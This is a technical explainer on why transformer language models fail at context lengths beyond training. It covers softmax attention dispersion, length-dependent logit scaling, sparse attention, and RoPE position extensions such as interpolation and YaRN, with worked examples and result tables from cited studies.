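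Wei trained transformers on the same grids. The transformers predicted single steps perfectly during training, but failed when they had to repeat the steps on larger grids. Wei attributes the failure to softmax, which makes the attention weights depend on how many cells share them.

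## How attention weights shrink as the context grows

Softmax divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens in the context. A context longer than the training window produces more attention logits than the model saw in training, even if each logit stays within its training range. As the number of logits rises, softmax spreads the weight over more tokens, which researchers call attention dispersion.

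### Why the weights tend to zero

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, derive dispersion from the assumption that the logits have fixed bounds. Suppose every logit lies between $m$ and $M$, and write $\delta = M - m$ for the spread. The numerator of a weight is at most $e^M$, and the denominator is a sum of $n$ terms, each at least $e^m$. Swapping the two bounds gives the smallest possible weight, so every weight satisfies

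$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \le w_k \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

The spread does not grow with $n$, so even the largest weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

Entropy, $H = -\sum_k w_k \log w_k$, measures how widely the weight is spread. It is zero when one token has all the weight and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when all tokens have equal weight. Since no weight exceeds $e^{\delta}/n$, each $-\log w_k$ is at least $\log n - \delta$, and therefore

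$$\log n - \delta \le H \le \log n$$

As $n$ grows, the fixed gap $\delta$ becomes negligible next to $\log n$, and the ratio of the entropy to its maximum tends to 1.

For example, if one relevant token has a logit of 8 and the other $n-1$ tokens have a logit of 0, the relevant token's weight is $e^8/(e^8 + n - 1)$. Since $e^8$ is about 2,981, this weight falls below one half once there are more than about 2,981 other tokens.

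| Context length | Weight of the relevant token | Entropy as a share of its maximum | Weight if logits are scaled by $\log n/\log 1{,}024$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.74 | 34% | 0.74 |
| 8,192 | 0.27 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 131,072 | 0.02 | 99% | 0.86 |

Attention logits in Llama-style models have fixed bounds, because normalization limits the length of each vector and the trained matrices can stretch it by at most a fixed factor. Veličković and colleagues prove that attention logits are also bounded in any transformer with a finite vocabulary, continuous feed-forward layers and softmax attention over the whole context.

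These bounds can be too loose to matter at practical lengths. When Veličković and colleagues gave the language model Gemma 2B a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the spread ranged from 2.3 to 14.8 across its heads, with an average of 5.7. A head with a spread of 5.7 can give one token at most 7% of the weight in a context of 4,000 tokens, while a head with a spread of 14.8 could still give one token 95% of the weight at 131,072 tokens. So although dispersion is certain in the limit, the length at which it begins to matter differs greatly between heads.

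Veličković and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy in a network with a single attention head, trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. The network was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 89.7% on sets of 128, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. The attention weights flattened as the sets grew, although the items came from the same distribution throughout.

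### Scaling the logits with length

One remedy sharpens the weights by multiplying every logit by a factor that grows with the context length $n$. Chiang and Cholak proposed a logarithmic factor in 2022, and early Qwen models use a factor of about $\log n/\log n_{\text{train}}$ beyond the training window $n_{\text{train}}$. The last column of the table applies this rule to the example. The base-2 logarithms of 131,072 and 1,024 are 17 and 10, so the factor is 1.7, the relevant logit rises from 8 to 13.6, and the weight rises to 0.86. This scaling keeps the weights close to their training range but pushes the logits beyond the range seen in training.

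To see why a logarithm is a natural choice, suppose the relevant token leads all others by $\Delta$ and the factor is $s \log n$. Its weight is then

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\Delta s \log n}} \approx \frac{1}{1 + n^{\,1 - s\Delta}}$$

As the context grows, the weight tends to 1 if $\Delta$ exceeds $1/s$ and to zero if $\Delta$ is smaller. In the example, $1/s$ is $\log 1{,}024$, or about 6.9, so with a lead of 8 the weight tends to 1. With a lead of 6, it would fall from 0.28 at 1,024 tokens to 0.17 at 131,072, compared with 0.003 without scaling.

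*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) applies this rule from the start of training. Scalable-Softmax (SSMax) multiplies the logits by $s \log n$, and the model learns a separate $s$ for each head, which adds only 144 parameters to a 162-million-parameter model. Nakanishi first let a model learn a separate factor for every context length up to 1,024, and the learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve.

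Nakanishi then tested whether models trained on 1,024 tokens could find a seven-digit number hidden in a longer text. The SSMax model retrieved it with fairly high accuracy at about ten times the training window, while the standard model failed beyond short contexts. Adding SSMax after training helped much less and worsened predictions on short texts. For the long tests, Nakanishi also changed a constant in the position encoding without retraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dispersion. That change alone harmed the standard model even on short texts.

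Theorists disagree about whether the logarithm is the right rule. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) study a simplified layer in which every pair of tokens has the same similarity $\rho$. They prove that the layer's behaviour changes at a scaling factor of $\log n/(1-\rho)$. Below this value the weights become nearly uniform, which pulls all the tokens towards one direction, while above it each token attends only to itself, so the layer moves no information between tokens.

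Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that the critical factor depends on how many rivals lie close to the highest logit. Let $N(t)$ be the number of tokens within $t$ of the highest logit, including the top token itself. The critical factor is

$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\log N(t)}{t}$$

In the example, all the rivals lie 8 below the top, so the critical value $\Lambda$ is $(\log n)/8$, which is 0.87 at 1,024 tokens and 1.47 at 131,072. Ordinary softmax has a factor of 1, which is above the critical value at the first length and below it at the second. Other arrangements of logits give other growth rates. For normally distributed logits, $\Lambda$ grows as $\sqrt{\log n}$. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) also attributes the competing rules to different arrangements of the rival scores.

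Hayase and Karakida also tested factors proportional to $(\log n)^{\xi}$. Beyond its training window of 8,192 tokens, Qwen-7B-Chat predicted text best with $\xi$ between 2 and 2.5. When they repeated Nakanishi's experiment on another small model, an exponent of 0.4 to 0.5 fitted the learned factors better than 1 did. Their fit is not directly comparable with Nakanishi's, because only Nakanishi's curve included an added constant. But the best exponents in their own two experiments differ so much that one exponent is unlikely to suit every model.

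### Weights of exactly zero

Softmax gives a positive weight to every token that isn't masked, so a million irrelevant tokens can together outweigh a relevant one. Sparse attention removes most of them from the sum. The simplest version keeps only the $k$ tokens with the highest logits, which limits the entropy of the weights to at most $\log k$ at any context length, as *DashAttention* (2026) notes.

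A function called entmax chooses the number of tokens from the logits themselves. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, use it in place of softmax. For a parameter $\alpha > 1$, the weight of token $i$ is

$$w_i = \max\bigl(0,\; (\alpha - 1)\,s_i - \tau\bigr)^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

where $s_i$ is the token's logit and the threshold $\tau$ makes the weights add up to 1. Any token whose scaled logit is below the threshold gets a weight of exactly zero. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the setting in most of their experiments, $\tau$ in the running example is 3. The relevant token gets $(4-3)^2 = 1$ and the others get 0, whether there are a thousand of them or a billion. Any lead of 2 or more has this result. A lead of only 1 still leaves the top token with at least 0.25 of the weight at every length, while softmax would give it 0.003 at 1,024 tokens.

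Entmax can still spread its weight if the number of tokens above the threshold grows in proportion to the context. It can also discard too much, because a longer context usually contains more extreme logits, which raise the threshold. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore propose adaptive-scalable entmax, which adds a length-dependent factor, $\delta + \beta(\log n)^{\gamma}$, where $\delta$ is now a constant and each head computes $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from the current token.

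The table shows the accuracy of four methods on sequences longer than those in training. In the first three tasks, small models trained on sequences of 64 tokens had to look up values by their keys, reverse a sequence or sort it. In the last two tasks, 420-million-parameter language models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens had to find a fact hidden in a text.

| Task | Length relative to training | Softmax | SSMax | Entmax | Adaptive-scalable entmax |
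|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up values | 1,024× | 3.0% | 26.7% | 9.3% | 95.3% |
| Reversing | 4× | 0% | 0% | 28.5% | 96.4% |
| Sorting | 8× | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden fact, simple | 8× | 0.8% | 75.2% | 1.2% | 97.4% |
| Hidden fact, harder | 4× | 0% | 14.8% | 7.2% | 25.4% |

On the simple hidden-fact test, plain entmax, which can give tokens a weight of exactly zero, barely outperformed softmax. Most of the improvement came from length scaling. SSMax beat adaptive-scalable entmax at copying sequences 64 times longer than those in training, scoring 95.8% against 86.6%, while softmax scored 85.5%. No method could sort sequences eight times the training length.

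In *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models*, Gao, Spratling and Gionfrida (2026) combine scaling and sparsity differently. They replace the exponential in softmax with softplus, $\log(1+e^x)$, which grows much more slowly, and include a factor of $\log n$. After normalizing the weights, they set every weight below the average of $1/n$ to zero, raise the rest to a power and normalize again. A model with 124 million parameters, trained this way on sequences of 1,024 tokens, kept a nearly constant prediction error on sequences up to 16 times as long.

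### Retrieval from a million tokens

Most of these tests use artificial tasks. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) study dispersion in a more realistic setting, where a model reads up to 10,000 documents (about a million tokens) and must identify the one that answers a question. They trained BlockSearch, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on collections of 256 documents. Each document has a random four-digit code, and the model answers with the code of the document it chooses.

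The design rules out some other explanations for failure. Tokens in a document attend only to that document, and only the question attends to the whole collection. Position numbers restart at each document, and the question always starts at position 300. A larger collection therefore uses only positions that occurred in training.

The next table shows the share of 400 questions from MS MARCO, a set of real web searches, for which each system found the right document. The dense retriever was trained from the same base model on the same data. It turns the question and each document into a vector and picks the document whose vector is closest to the question's, so its search doesn't use a softmax to divide weight among the documents.

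| Documents | BlockSearch | BlockSearch with SSMax | BlockSearch with shortlist | Dense retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 95.5% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 33.8% | 38.2% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 16.5% | 18.8% | 20.2% |

The dense retriever's decline shows that the task itself becomes harder, since larger collections contain more documents that resemble the right one. But BlockSearch falls almost to zero, so it must have another problem.

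Gollapudi and colleagues looked for that problem in layer 19, where the model determines the first digit of its answer. As the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The output as a whole shrank by only 36%, because content from other documents took the right document's place, so checking the output's magnitude would reveal little. The answers also looked normal. The model gave 78 different codes for 100 questions, so it was not repeating a default answer.

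Dispersion in the strict sense explains only part of this collapse. In the six heads that did most of the retrieval, the ratio of the right document's weight to the combined weight of all the others fell by a factor of about 2,800. Making the collection 20 times larger would reduce this ratio by a factor of 20 if the logits stayed the same. The remaining factor of about 140 arose because the right document's logits fell relative to those of other documents.

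Since each document attends only to itself, its keys are almost the same in a small collection as in a large one. The lower logits must therefore come mainly from a change in the query, which depends on earlier layers that attend to the whole collection. Dispersion in those layers could have degraded the query, or they could have attended strongly to the wrong documents. The measurements do not distinguish between these causes.

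Both remedies closed most of the gap to the dense retriever. The first, SSMax, was built in during training and raised the right document's share of the weight in the retrieval heads tenfold at 10,000 documents, though only to 0.019. The second, document-level sparse attention, scores all documents at layer 16 and lets later layers attend only to the 256 highest-scoring ones. Together they reached about 20%. A learned constant in the softmax denominator, which can absorb unneeded weight, reached only 2.5%.

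The gains also appeared on LIMIT, a benchmark of questions about short biographies, such as who likes a particular plant. With 10,000 biographies (about 1.7 million tokens), BlockSearch with both remedies was right 13.5% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the dense retriever and 0.1% for the unmodified model. Accuracy was still falling as the collection grew.

### When a distractor scores higher

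Sharpening cannot correct a wrong ranking. If every logit is multiplied by $\beta$, the weight of the evidence relative to a distractor is

$$\frac{w_{\text{evidence}}}{w_{\text{distractor}}} = e^{\beta(s_{\text{evidence}} - s_{\text{distractor}})}$$

When the distractor has the higher logit, a larger $\beta$ makes this ratio smaller. Suppose the running example, at 131,072 tokens, also has a distractor with a logit of 9. Without scaling, the evidence gets 0.02 of the weight and the distractor gets 0.06. With a factor of 1.7, the evidence gets 0.15 and the distractor gets 0.82, so the layer's output comes mostly from the distractor. Entmax with $\alpha = 1.5$ gives nearly the same split, and if the distractor's logit exceeded the evidence's by 2 or more, the evidence would get zero weight.

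Longer contexts also make it more likely that some irrelevant token has a high logit. Suppose the logits of irrelevant tokens are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The chance that at least one exceeds 8 is about 3% among 1,024 tokens and 98% among 131,072. Veličković and colleagues found that when a model had to pick the largest item in a large set, the wrong item sometimes had the highest logit, so they advise against giving all the weight to the top item. Their milder method, which sets the sharpness from the entropy of the weights, raised accuracy on 1,024 items only from 53.8% to 57.7%.

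The shortlist experiment fits the same explanation. At 10,000 documents, the shortlist contained the right document for 96% of questions, but the model named it for only 18.8%. The shortlist held at most 256 documents, as many as in training, so the main difficulty was probably telling the right one from its closest rivals. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* that two sparse designs with almost equally stable entropy differed sharply in how often they ranked the evidence first.

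Correcting wrong rankings requires changing the logits relative to one another. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) does this with a few training steps on the input text, which update only the matrices that produce the queries and leave the stored keys and values unchanged. The method improved results on more than 15 datasets for Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and it outperformed using the same amount of computation to generate extra reasoning tokens.

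## Token positions beyond the training length

An attention logit by itself depends on the content of two tokens, not their positions, so most transformers encode position explicitly. A context longer than the training window contains positions, or distances between tokens, that never occurred in training. A model can fail for this reason even before its attention weights spread out. Restarting the position numbers at each document avoided this problem in the million-token retrieval experiment described above, but an ordinary long document is numbered continuously.

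### Learned absolute positions

A learned absolute encoding is a table with one vector per position. The model adds vector $j$ to the embedding of the token at position $j$. If a context runs past the end of the table, the software usually stops with an error, which makes this one of the few range violations that isn't silent. But if the table has rows that training never used, the model uses them without an error.

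Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) explain in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* that the rows for positions beyond the training length have no effect on the training loss, because no training sequence reaches them. The rows therefore keep their random starting values, or shrink towards zero if training uses weight decay, which reduces every weight slightly at each step. In both cases they hold no information about position.

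Singh and colleagues trained a single attention head on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens to copy the token just before the last one. With learned position embeddings, its accuracy on longer sequences of up to 48 tokens was about 7%, compared with 5% for guessing. The head kept attending to a fixed position inside the training range. Interpolating the embedding table or reusing its last trained row did not help.

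The same head with rotary position embedding (RoPE) was still 83% accurate at 48 tokens. RoPE makes the logit depend on the distance between two tokens, not on their absolute positions, so a rule such as "attend two tokens back" is the same at every length. Singh and colleagues prove that the preferred distance stays the same in longer sequences as long as no newly available distance gets a higher logit. This condition held in their small models, where accuracy fell only gradually, through dispersion, but it often does not hold in large language models.

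### RoPE as a sum of rotations

RoPE divides the coordinates of each query and key into $h$ pairs and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position $p$, it rotates pair $n$ by the angle $p\,\omega_n$, where $\omega_n = B^{-n/h}$ and $B$ is a constant called the base. When a query and a key are $m$ tokens apart, the rotations change the angle between their arrows by $m\,\omega_n$. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so the attention logit is

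$$S(m) = \sum_{n=0}^{h-1} r_n \cos(m\,\omega_n + \varphi_n)$$

Here $r_n$ is the product of the two lengths divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, and $\varphi_n$ is the angle between the arrows before rotation. The content of the tokens determines $r_n$ and $\varphi_n$, while the distance affects only the term $m\,\omega_n$. (In 16-bit arithmetic, rounding can also distort large positions, which is a separate problem.)

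Llama 3 uses a base of 500,000 and 64 pairs. The table shows how far some of these pairs turn over an 8,192-token training window and over a context 16 times as long.

| Pair | Tokens per full turn | Turns in 8,192 tokens | Turns in 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 1,304 | 20,861 |
| 16 | 167 | 49 | 784 |
| 32 | 4,443 | 1.8 | 29.5 |
| 35 | 8,219 | 0.997 | 15.9 |
| 48 | about 118,000 | 0.07 | 1.1 |
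| 63 | about 2.56 million | 0.003 | 0.05 |

Pairs 35 to 63 never complete a turn within 8,192 tokens, so a longer context rotates them to angles that never occurred in training. Pair 48, for example, covers only the first 25 degrees in training but the whole circle in the longer context. Pair 63's maximum angle rises from about 1 degree to 18 degrees. The faster pairs complete at least one turn in training, so longer distances give them familiar angles, though in new combinations.

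A model's predictions can become much worse beyond its training length. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) tested a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and a training window of 2,048 tokens. Its perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave it as uncertain as it is about the next token, rose from 7.2 at 2,048 tokens to above 1,000 at 4,096. The model also could not answer a question at position 3,000 from evidence at position 2,900, although 100 tokens is well within the distances it was trained on. This fits the condition that Singh and colleagues identified, because a wrongly high logit for a distant token can take attention weight from a near one.

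To explain the failure, Chen and colleagues fitted sums of rotations to random values between −1 and 1 inside the window. The fitted curves sometimes exceeded 8,000 outside the window. Such a curve needs very large coefficients $r_n$ that cancel one another inside the window, and they note that penalizing large coefficients in the fit can remove the effect. The experiment therefore shows that very large logits are possible, but not that trained models produce them. Rotation does not change the length of a query or key, so no logit can exceed the sum of the $r_n$ at any distance. Logits of ordinary size could be enough to cause the failure if they direct attention to the wrong tokens.

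### Position interpolation and YaRN

Position interpolation, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids unseen angles by compressing positions. To extend a window of $L$ tokens to $L'$, it replaces position $p$ with $pL/L'$. With a scale factor $s = L'/L$ of 4, position 32,000 becomes 8,000 and neighbouring tokens lie a quarter of a position apart. Compressing positions this way is equivalent to dividing every rotation speed $\omega_n$ by $s$.

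Interpolating positions reduced the LLaMA model's perplexity at 8,192 tokens from above 1,000 to below 20 without any retraining, and 1,000 steps of further training lowered it to 6.95. Without interpolation, more than 10,000 steps of further training extended the effective window only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens. Chen and colleagues also derive an upper bound for interpolation that is about 600 times smaller than one for extrapolation. The interpolation bound limits how far a logit deviates from a straight line between known logits, while the extrapolation bound limits the size of the logit itself, so actual logits need not differ by anything like that factor.

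A drawback of interpolation is that it slows the fast pairs along with the slow ones. The fastest pair normally turns by 57 degrees from one token to the next, but only by 3.6 degrees with $s = 16$. If its arrows start out aligned, moving the key by one token normally reduces their cosine from 1 to 0.54, but with this interpolation only to 0.998. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) report in *YaRN* that models extended with position interpolation began to degrade beyond a factor of about 8, even after further training.

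One remedy is to raise the base. Changing it from $B$ to $B'$ slows pair $n$ by a factor of $(B'/B)^{n/h}$, which leaves the fastest pair unchanged and slows the slowest ones most. Code Llama used this method in 2023 with a base of one million. Some pairs can still reach angles that did not occur in training, and finding the best base usually takes trial and error.

YaRN treats each pair according to the number of turns it makes in the training window:

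1. Compute $t_n = L\,\omega_n/2\pi$, the number of turns pair $n$ makes in $L$ tokens.
2. If $t_n$ is below 1, divide $\omega_n$ by $s$, as in position interpolation.
3. If $t_n$ is above 32, leave $\omega_n$ unchanged.
4. In between, set $\gamma = (t_n - 1)/31$ and use the blend $(1-\gamma)\,\omega_n/s + \gamma\,\omega_n$.
5. Multiply every attention logit by $(0.1\ln s + 1)^2$.

Peng and colleagues found that limits of 1 and 32 work well for Llama models. In the example with base 500,000, step 2 slows the 29 slowest pairs by the full factor, step 3 leaves the 19 fastest unchanged, and step 4 partly slows the remaining 16. The last step counters dispersion by sharpening the attention weights. For $s = 16$, it multiplies the logits by 1.63, a value given by a formula that Peng and colleagues fitted to LLaMA models. They extended Llama 2 models to 128K tokens with 600 further training steps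 on texts only 64K tokens long.

A fixed scale factor also changes short inputs that needed no adjustment. Peng and colleagues therefore describe a dynamic version that sets $s$ to the current length divided by $L$, but never below 1. Changing $s$ changes the rotation of every earlier token, so if the software stores keys after rotating them, the model will use keys rotated at different speeds without producing an error.

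### When stretching helps and when it hurts

Stretching works best if the useful distances grow with the context. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, 2026) describes the trade-off for a pair of dimensions rotating at speed $\omega$. Half a turn takes $\pi/\omega$ tokens, which is the longest range over which a larger distance always means a larger difference in angle. The shortest distance $m$ at which $1-\cos(\omega m)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$ is $\arccos(1-\tau)/\omega$. Dividing $\omega$ by $s$ multiplies both distances by $s$, so the pair covers more distance but separates nearby positions less well.

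In one experiment, a small model read eight pairs of items and learned to retrieve a pair near the middle. At this length, attending to the middle and attending a fixed distance back give the same result. When the sequence doubled to 16 pairs, the unmodified model still attended the fixed distance back, while interpolation with a factor of 2 moved its attention towards the middle. The correct behaviour depends on the task, so interpolation can repair one model behaviour and break another.

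Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie found that interpolation made Llama 2 worse at arithmetic. They gave the model, which has a window of 4,096 tokens, long lists of short arithmetic problems. A longer list contains more problems, but the distances between tokens within each problem stay the same. Interpolation let the model answer some problems beyond its window but lowered its accuracy at every length.

Overall perplexity partly hid this loss, because interpolation could lower it even when few answers were right. At 16K tokens, perplexity on the answer digits was about 16, worse than the 10 that comes from guessing uniformly among ten digits. Low average perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a model can use its extended context.

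### Current practice

Most open language models since 2022 use RoPE, according to the survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026). Developers now usually combine a higher base or YaRN with further training on long texts, which brings the longer positions into the training range. The final model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) has a base of 4 million and a scale factor of 32 after four stages of such training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes extending a model from 4K to 64K tokens with a base of 8 million and YaRN. Keeping a base of 10,000 without YaRN gave much worse results, though this comparison changes both settings at once.

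In many recent models, some layers attend only to a short window of recent tokens. These layers never process long distances, so they don't need slower rotations. Mellum 2, which extends its context from 8K to 128K, applies YaRN only in the layers that attend to the full context. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports scores on RULER, a set of artificial long-context tasks, of 0.64 at 64K tokens with this method, 0.52 with a higher base in every layer, and 0.33 with no change. Gemma 3 introduced this selective approach with position interpolation, and OLMo 3 adopted it with YaRN. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) notes that OLMo 3 used a scale factor of 8 during its original training.

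Users also extend the context length of finished models without further training. *Jet-Long* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps exact positions for the most recent 2,048 tokens and compresses only the positions of more distant ones. Each group of $G$ distant tokens shares one position number, where $G$ is the context length divided by the training length, rounded up to a whole number. At or below the training length, $G$ is 1 and the model is unchanged.

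Tang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 models with a 32K-token window. The table gives average RULER accuracy over six lengths from 4K to 128K.

| Method | 1.7 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 60.9% | 73.1% |
| YaRN with a fixed factor | 53.0% | 78.5% |
| Higher base, adjusted to the current length | 69.1% | 83.5% |
| Jet-Long | 73.9% | 86.7% |

For the smaller model, fixed YaRN was worse on average than no change. Four of the six lengths lie within the training window, so a loss of accuracy on short inputs may have outweighed the gain on long ones.

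Some models avoid the problem by leaving out RoPE. Kimi K3 has no explicit positions in its attention layers and uses a recurrent mechanism with decay to track token order. Its developers continued training at lengths up to a million tokens without rescaling any rotation, according to the same survey.

### Semantic reversal and positional insensitivity

Adjusting the rotation speeds does not remove every weakness of RoPE. In *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, Wu, Du and Peng (2026) study one attention head with fixed query and key vectors and define two ways it can fail. One is semantic reversal, in which key A has a higher logit than key B when both are at distance zero from the query, but a lower logit when both are at some other distance. If $D(m)$ is the logit of A minus the logit of B at distance $m$, the reversal probability $p_{\text{rev}}(M)$ is the share of distances from 0 to $M-1$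 at which $D(m)$ is negative.

Positional insensitivity means that moving a key by one token hardly changes its logit. The measure is

$$g(m) = \frac{|S(m+1) - S(m)|}{\sqrt{\sum_n r_n^2}}$$

and the head is insensitive at distance $m$ if $g(m)$ falls below a chosen threshold $\zeta$.

A simple margin shows why the two requirements conflict. Let $D(m) = 2\cos(\omega m) + a\cos m$, where $\omega$ is the speed of pair 48 in the earlier table. At short distances the first, slow term stays near 2, so with $a = 1$ the margin lies between 1 and 3 and stays positive. With $a = 3$ it is negative at about 27% of distances. With $a = 0$ it is stable, but moving the keys by one token changes it by at most 0.0001. At around 59,000 tokens, the slow pair has made half a turn and contributes −2, so even the margin with $a = 1$ is negative.

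Wu, Du and Peng turn this conflict into a theorem about longer windows. As the window $M$ grows, more pairs complete enough turns to behave like noise with an average near zero. The slow pairs that remain turn ever less per token relative to the window, so they contribute little to the difference between neighbours. Keeping $g$ above the threshold therefore requires a larger share of fast components, which raises the theorem's lower bound on the reversal probability. For a tolerated reversal probability $\delta$, there is a length $M_{\max}$ such that

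$$M > M_{\max} \;\Rightarrow\; p_{\text{rev}}(M) > \delta \quad \text{or} \quad \max_m g(m) < \zeta$$

where $g$ now measures the response of the margin $D$ itself.

The theorem requires that all coordinates of the head rotate, that the rotation speeds form a geometric series, and that the margin have the same coefficients at every window length. It covers only a chosen set of window lengths at which a normal distribution predicts the reversal probability within a stated error. The tolerance $\delta$ must lie between the bound's values at the shortest and longest of these windows. The theorem does not guarantee that the head works below $M_{\max}$, and it does not cover how a whole model combines many heads.

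Wu, Du and Peng call their estimate deliberately conservative. If $\zeta$ is at most about 80% of the largest response any head could have, the bound on the reversal probability is zero until even the slowest pair counts as fast. With Llama 3's base and 64 pairs, the slowest pair cannot count as fast below about 1.5 million tokens, because a pair that has made less than 0.6 of a turn does not average out. So for most thresholds, the theorem does not rule out any shorter window for such a head. The conflict it describes can still matter at much shorter lengths, as the simple margin above illustrates.

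The paper also introduces RoPE Profiler, a tool that takes queries and keys saved during a normal test run and recalculates their logits at other distances. It then ranks tasks by their estimated risk of reversal and of insensitivity. Across 49 task settings, reasoning tasks ranked higher for reversal, and tasks that require finding one of several similar keys ranked higher for insensitivity. The rankings for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agreed moderately (rank correlation 0.66) but differed sharply on three tasks that ask for the item next to a given one. The ranks only compare tasks, so they cannot show that a reversal caused a particular wrong answer.

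Wu, Du and Peng used these ranks to guide changes to selected heads, without retraining. They strengthened the heads' fast components, weakened them, or stopped them from rotating. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 settings for Qwen, by up to 20 percentage points, and in 32 of 49 for Llama, by up to 25. These are the best results among several candidate adjustments, which were chosen and measured on the same examples, so some of the gain may be due to chance. Even with this advantage, about a third of the settings did not improve.

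### Models without explicit positions

A transformer with no explicit position encoding (NoPE) can still learn about order from the causal mask. The first token attends only to itself, the second to two tokens, and so on, which lets the model infer roughly how many tokens came before. NoPE has no position table or rotation angles that a longer input could exceed, but the position information it learns still has a training range. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) found that beyond the training window, hidden position signals in such models leave the range seen in training and disrupt the attention weights.

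NoPE handles new distances well when the context length stays fixed. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, trained models on contexts of 256 tokens to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens. They then tested the models on new delays without lengthening the context. NoPE performed best and RoPE worst. RoPE's angles for these distances had all occurred in training, so unseen angles can't explain its failure. It probably failed because training had never required copying over such distances. The same cause may explain some of RoPE's failures in long contexts.

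Longer training can make NoPE worse on long contexts. Hu and colleagues trained a NoPE model on 8K-token sequences and used small networks, called probes, to predict each token's position from the model's activations. The probes' error was 40% lower than that of a constant guess after 10,000 training steps and 47% lower after 30,000. Between those steps, average retrieval accuracy rose from 82.3% to 88.7% at 8K tokens but fell from 42.0% to 1.0% at 128K.

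These results suggest that the model overfitted to positions inside the window, a problem that regularization may reduce. They do not prove this, since other properties of the model also changed during training. *Key-Value Means* (2026) also proposes that NoPE's weaknesses in its own experiments arose because reliance on absolute positions grows with training at a fixed length. Nevermann and Gros kept the context length fixed, so they did not run their NoPE models on positions outside the learned range.

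### Weighing unseen positions against dispersion

The study by Hu and colleagues helps separate the effect of unseen positions from that of dispersion. They trained models with 345 million parameters on contexts of 8K tokens and varied the position encoding and the attention design separately. One encoding, HoPE, keeps RoPE's rotation for pairs that complete a turn within 4,096 tokens and stops all slower pairs from rotating, so no pair can reach an unseen angle.

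The table compares full attention with sparse designs that select blocks of text. It shows their accuracy on single-needle retrieval, the task of finding one fact hidden in a long text. HiLS and NSA (Native Sparse Attention) select a fixed number of blocks per query, while DashAttention can select more as the context grows. The last column gives the average change in attention entropy from 8K to 64K tokens, in natural-logarithm units.

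| Attention and encoding | 8K | 16K | 32K | 128K | Entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, RoPE | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | not reported |
| Full, RoPE with YaRN | 100% | 99% | 92% | 44% | not reported |
| Full, HoPE | 100% | 99% | 75% | 0% | 2.64 |
| Full, HoPE with logit scaling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 1.31 |
| HiLS, RoPE | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.73 |
| HiLS, NoPE | 99% | 92% | 44% | 3% | 1.45 |
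| HiLS, HoPE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.20 |
| NSA, HoPE | 89% | 61% | 25% | 9% | 0.31 |
| DashAttention, HoPE | 85% | 71% | 13% | 0% | 1.38 |

Each figure is based on 100 examples. Hu and colleagues gave the model the correct preceding tokens when scoring each token of the answer, so accuracy might be lower if the model had to write the whole answer itself. About 5% of the training samples were similar retrieval tasks.

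At 16K tokens, full attention scored 0% with RoPE and 99% with HoPE. Both models spread attention over the same number of tokens, so the larger number of tokens alone cannot explain RoPE's score. The models differ in the rotation of the slow pairs. YaRN restored the score to 99% without retraining, which supports the same conclusion, but less directly, because YaRN also sharpens the attention weights.

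At greater lengths, dispersion is enough to make retrieval fail. The accuracy of full attention with HoPE fell to 1% at 64K, although it had no unseen angles. Hu and colleagues multiplied each query beyond position 8,192 by $1 + 0.1\ln(p/8192)$, where $p$ is its position. This raised accuracy at 64K to 100% without changing any rotation. In these models, unseen angles made retrieval fail as soon as the context doubled, while dispersion reduced accuracy mostly from 32K onwards.

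The remedies worked less well on harder tasks. When the text contained several similar facts, accuracy at 128K tokens was 39% for RoPE with YaRN and 48% for HoPE with logit scaling. When the model had to follow a chain of variable assignments, the scores were 1% and 6%, respectively.

NSA's entropy changed almost as little as HiLS's, so its failure probably comes from the wrong rankings described earlier. NSA ranked the block containing the fact first in at least one layer for 29% of questions at 8K and 10% at 64K. HiLS with HoPE did so for 97% and 98%.

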